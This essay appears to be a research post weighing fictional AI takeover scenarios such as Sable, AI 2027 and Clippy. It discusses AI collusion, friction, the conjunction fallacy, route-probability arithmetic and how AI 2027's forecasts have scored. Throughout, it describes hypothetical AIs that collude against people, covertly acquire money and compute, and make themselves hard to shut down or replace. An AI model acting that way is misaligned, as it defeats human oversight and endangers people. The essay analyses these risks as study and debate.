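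Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other and not with people, when only one of them has to inform on the rest. People can offer that AI a reward backed by courts and laws, whereas its fellow plotters are planning to lie and break the law, so it has little reason to trust their promises. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer an AI a large share of all future resources, even to save themselves, and might be unable to tell which AI was lying. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce any bargain with a superintelligence once it had no further use for them.

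Davidson's argument works best while the AIs are only somewhat cleverer than people. An AI that informed on the others could then give people evidence they could check, such as a record of another AI trying to copy its own weights, and people would still control things the informer wanted. If 20 AIs each independently had a 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Twenty copies of the same model would add much less protection, because they would tend to make the same choice.

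Once AIs are far cleverer than people, Ruthenis's objection is hard to answer, and rivalry among the AIs may only change which of them wins. Even a lasting balance among them might not leave much room for humans. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a future where many AIs compete and cooperate without any one taking over, and notes that they might keep copying themselves until resources ran short.

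### Three beliefs that decide the dispute

Whether delay helps people depends mostly on how many independent AIs there are, how visible their growth is and how much people rely on them.

| | Delay helps people if | Delay helps the AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AIs | Several differently trained AIs stay close in ability, and at least one is trustworthy | One AI, or a group of allied AIs, has a long lead |
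| Visibility | The AI has to steal or hide, so any trace causes alarm | Its growth is lawful and welcome |
| Dependence | People can switch it off at a bearable cost | Hospitals, armies and power grids can't run without it |

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the number of AIs. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he expects a handful of superintelligent systems to control both the robot armies and the information people see. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, which supports Buterin for now. But a gap of a few months could matter much more if AI research sped up. In *AI 2027*, six months separate Agent-3 in June 2027 from a superintelligence in December.

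Whether a delay would let people stop the AI also depends on the story. An extra year would probably give people time to shut down Clippy, because it runs on stolen devices that their owners want back and nobody depends on it. Agent-5 could use the same year to make itself harder to replace.

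## What a story can prove about the real risk

Whether a year's delay would save anyone depends on which story is closest to the truth, and telling a story well doesn't settle that. An author might use a takeover scenario to illustrate an argument made elsewhere, to show that at least one path to takeover is possible, or to forecast what will happen. Leaving out friction weakens the scenario in a different way for each of these purposes.

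Suppose the author forgets that the AI would have to wait three weeks for identity checks before it could rent computers. This doesn't matter if the story is only an illustration, provided the argument behind it doesn't need the AI to be quick. It also doesn't matter in a story meant to show that takeover is possible, if the AI could safely wait the three weeks. But if somebody would find and delete the AI in that time, the story fails to show that takeover is possible. A forecast is wrong whether or not the AI could wait, though its errors may partly cancel out. For example, *AI 2027* leaves out the memory shortage and the wait for grid connections, but OpenBrain also earns less in 2026 than its real counterparts reportedly do.

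Showing that takeover is possible also proves little, because one possible path is enough to show it, however unlikely that path is. A reader who accepts that takeover is possible still doesn't know whether the chance of it is 50% or one in a million.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim for Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's story as an illustration. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they say that their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book, which the story ties together. They can't predict the order of future breakthroughs, just as they can't predict the exact weather a month from now. But if nearly every path leads to the same end, people can predict the end without knowing the path. Sable's path is one of many, and they picked it arbitrarily.

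They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and they aren't sure that anything like it will happen soon. They expect the real future to be much stranger. Someone explaining social media to an audience in 1925 would have had to explain a series of other unfamiliar technologies first, since most of the audience had never listened to the radio. They call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because a story with that much explanation would be hard to follow and harder to believe.

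This is a good defence against anyone who thinks a flaw in Sable's bank fraud refutes the book. But if the authors chose the details to make the story easy to follow, Sable's success in getting money and GPUs isn't evidence that a real AI would succeed. That evidence has to come from the general argument. As Kraus summarises it, a superintelligence could in principle think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself within minutes and find strategies nobody can anticipate. It would also use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. These are reasons to expect it to handle friction better than people do, but they don't show how much time or money an AI with 2,000 GPUs would need, so the general argument has the same gap as the story.

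Kraus also complains that the rest of the world barely changes as Sable is developed. By the time its training ends, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus thinks the years before such a system could bring job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism incidents, which might alarm governments into acting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thinks would need a book of its own.

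The authors started the story early because a world like today's is easier to describe, which probably explains much of what Kraus dislikes. But a world that had built Sable would already have changed. The difference matters little if the story is meant to illustrate how an AI might plan, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know how alert Sable's opponents would be.

### Can anyone test the argument?

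In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book has little besides illustrations. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They point out that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter on why AI systems would have alien motives has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research.

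Barnett and his co-authors complain mainly that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions about today's systems that could prove them wrong. If an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it was trained to seem friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

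In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader replied that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so if the theory is right, we should expect not to see them yet. The reader added that a logical argument isn't worthless just because nobody has yet observed its conclusion. That is true, but a valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true, and some of the premises here are factual claims about the world.

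The premises about resources are easier to test than the ones about motives. Researchers can measure how much an agent earns, how long it takes to obtain hardware and how soon anyone notices a break-in, but they can't yet reliably determine a model's motives by examining its internals. So the objection that takeover stories are unfalsifiable applies much less to the part where the AI acquires resources.

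Barnett and his co-authors also argue that an AI wouldn't go straight from harmless to unbeatable. Microsoft, for example, would be very hard to switch off but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice faults and correct them, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer.

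Friction matters a good deal to this disagreement because it affects how long an AI stays in the middle range. But the extra time is useful only if the AI's faults show. In November 2025, Barnett and his co-authors wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems. Nobody has caught AI agents planning to kill everyone, but by that standard, agents breaking into other companies became a plausible risk in 2026.

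### Why detail is persuasive

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that people often judge otherwise, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one possible cause of a suspension.

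Students made the same mistake. One group put the probability of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 3.1%, while another put the probability of such a flood anywhere in North America, from any cause, at 2.2%.

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that each group of forecasters saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

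The fallacy gives readers a reason to distrust the feeling that a takeover story is likely. It also complicates the critics' demand for more friction. If an author adds an identity check and a way for the AI to get past it, that exact story becomes less likely, because two more things have to happen. But it may well feel more convincing, because the author seems to have thought of everything. The cloud companies in Gwern's story, with their account limits and video calls, have some of this effect. A story that includes its obstacles is much easier to check, but the extra realism isn't a sign that the events will happen.

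Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible or set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate that probability. One reason was the conjunction fallacy. Another was that people tend to rate an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan, as likelier than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A reader who follows Sable's plan step by step may therefore underrate the chance that one of many small accidents would ruin it. But takeover by any AI, by any method, could also come about in many ways, so a reader who dismisses every story as far-fetched may underrate the total probability of takeover.

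### How much do extra routes add?

Yudkowsky and Soares say ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. They sketch three other beginnings. In one, somebody finds a better way for AI to learn or remember. In another, progress stalls for a decade before a new method arrives. In the third, AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy until the systems could cut people out by acting together.

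Additional routes to takeover can make it much more likely that at least one works. Suppose, for illustration, that a route has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. If there are ten such routes and they are entirely independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.078)^10, or about 55%.

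But if all ten routes depend on the same step, they all fail when that step fails. The chance that at least one of them works is then 0.6 × (1 − (1 − 0.6^4)^10), or about 45%. The chance falls further as the routes share more steps.

| Steps that all ten routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One | 45% |
| Two | 33% |
| Three | 21% |
| Four | 13% |
| All five | 7.8% |

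A hundred independent routes would make success almost certain, but if they all shared a step with a 60% chance of success, the overall chance could never rise above 60%, however many routes were added. If the shared step were harder, with only a 10% chance of success, ten routes together would have a 7.5% chance, slightly less than the single route at the start.

An AI could also switch methods partway through, as Sable can when it needs money. Suppose it has three independent options at each of the five steps, each with a 60% chance of working. It then gets past any given step 93.6% of the time and completes all five 72% of the time, which is a better chance than ten separate routes would give it. But if one of the steps has only one option, the chance of completing all five drops to 46%.

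All these figures hold only if the AI can try again after a failure. If its first failure gets it shut down, it can't try the other routes, although another company's AI might try one of them later.

The published stories don't all depend on the same step to get money, but their assumptions about superintelligence have more in common. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology plan, Clippy's new training method and OpenBrain's research all require thinking to replace most of the experiments that people would need. If it can't, all three slow down, so a fourth story with the same assumption would add very little evidence.

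Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of human-level AI workers doesn't depend on that assumption, and neither does gradual disempowerment. Both depend instead on people putting AI to work on an enormous scale. If the ten invented routes fell into two groups of five, each with its own shared step, the chance that at least one worked would be about 51%. So stories of different kinds add much more to the overall probability than extra stories of one kind. Every story about a hostile AI also assumes that its makers failed to give it harmless goals, and finding more ways for it to get money doesn't make that failure more likely.

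### Should sceptics write their own stories?

Yudkowsky and Soares encourage unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed account of how everything goes. In their experience, optimistic stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give goals that suit its makers. *AI 2027* also invited alternatives, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best.

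This demand is fair to make of someone who predicts that things will go well, since they are also making a forecast and shouldn't escape scrutiny by being vague. It is less fair to make of someone who claims only that Sable's story has a gap, just as a mathematician who finds a missing step in a proof doesn't have to prove the opposite.

Suppose a sceptic expects the AI to fail somewhere in a twenty-step plan, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. The plan then fails 64% of the time, but no story about a failure at one particular step has more than a 5% chance of being right. Any honest story the sceptic wrote would look contrived, even though the sceptic would probably be right that the plan fails. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument for their own side when they say that anyone could find implausible details in whatever story they told.

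The exercise can still be useful. Dean's 2032 scenario worked out when physical delays would affect the outcome, which just complaining that other stories omit them wouldn't have done. It would be fairer to ask sceptics who don't want to write a whole story which step they expect to fail and what evidence would change their minds.

### How AI 2027 has scored so far

*AI 2027*, unlike Sable's story, is a forecast, and its authors have begun to grade it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he thinks it is worth working out specific possibilities in detail, even when each one is unlikely. The authors have since added a note that when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

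In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The predictions covered money and compute as well as AI ability.

| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
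| Growth in compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, so the team averaged by category to stop compute from dominating the score. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) described the result as progress towards AGI at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace, but the score also includes revenue and company valuations. The team also scored its own predictions, although it published the spreadsheet.

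In July 2026, the team added a note that the figure was now more like 75%. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, a leading AI company would reach a point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the questions, because they had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute. They also recorded some clear misses, including that China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects and that a survey showed no rise in how important the public considered AI.

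Revenue has done best against the scenario's predictions. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 80% score for money averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which had been moving at 44% of the predicted speed. That implies revenue was moving at about 116% of the predicted speed. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead and valuation had roughly caught up.

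This is evidence for the early part of the story, where a company with eager investors turns money into compute. The events of 2025 give little support to the criticism that this part goes too smoothly. But people ran the companies and signed the contracts, so we can infer little about whether Clippy or Sable could do the same in secret.

The score for research speed matters more, because faster research is how OpenBrain makes up for its shortage of hardware, but it is also the hardest to measure. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. For coding alone, a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times, and Kokotajlo's median estimate was two. In the comments on the February grading, the AI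 Futures Project said that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR's first study hadn't come out yet.

Kokotajlo uses the scores to adjust the whole timetable. If events are roughly following the predicted course but at 75% of the speed, he pushes back the later milestones to match. This works for a delay that affects every stage equally, but it would miss a chokepoint that hasn't yet begun to matter, as the 500-GPU cap hadn't in the first month of the invented example near the beginning.

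Good scores also can't show who is right when people expected the same early results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives Lifland and Mechanize as an example. Someone can expect the same progress on benchmarks as Lifland but expect AGI later, because they think benchmarks reveal less about how close AGI is. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* made a similar point about alignment, saying that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

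The predictions for 2027 should be a better test of the argument about friction. In the scenario, research on methods goes 50 times faster while the supply of chips grows far more slowly. If a real company comes close to that speed, the critics' best argument about compute will have failed. If research levels off at two or three times its old speed, even with hundreds of thousands of capable AI researchers, OpenBrain's route to superintelligence will look much less plausible.
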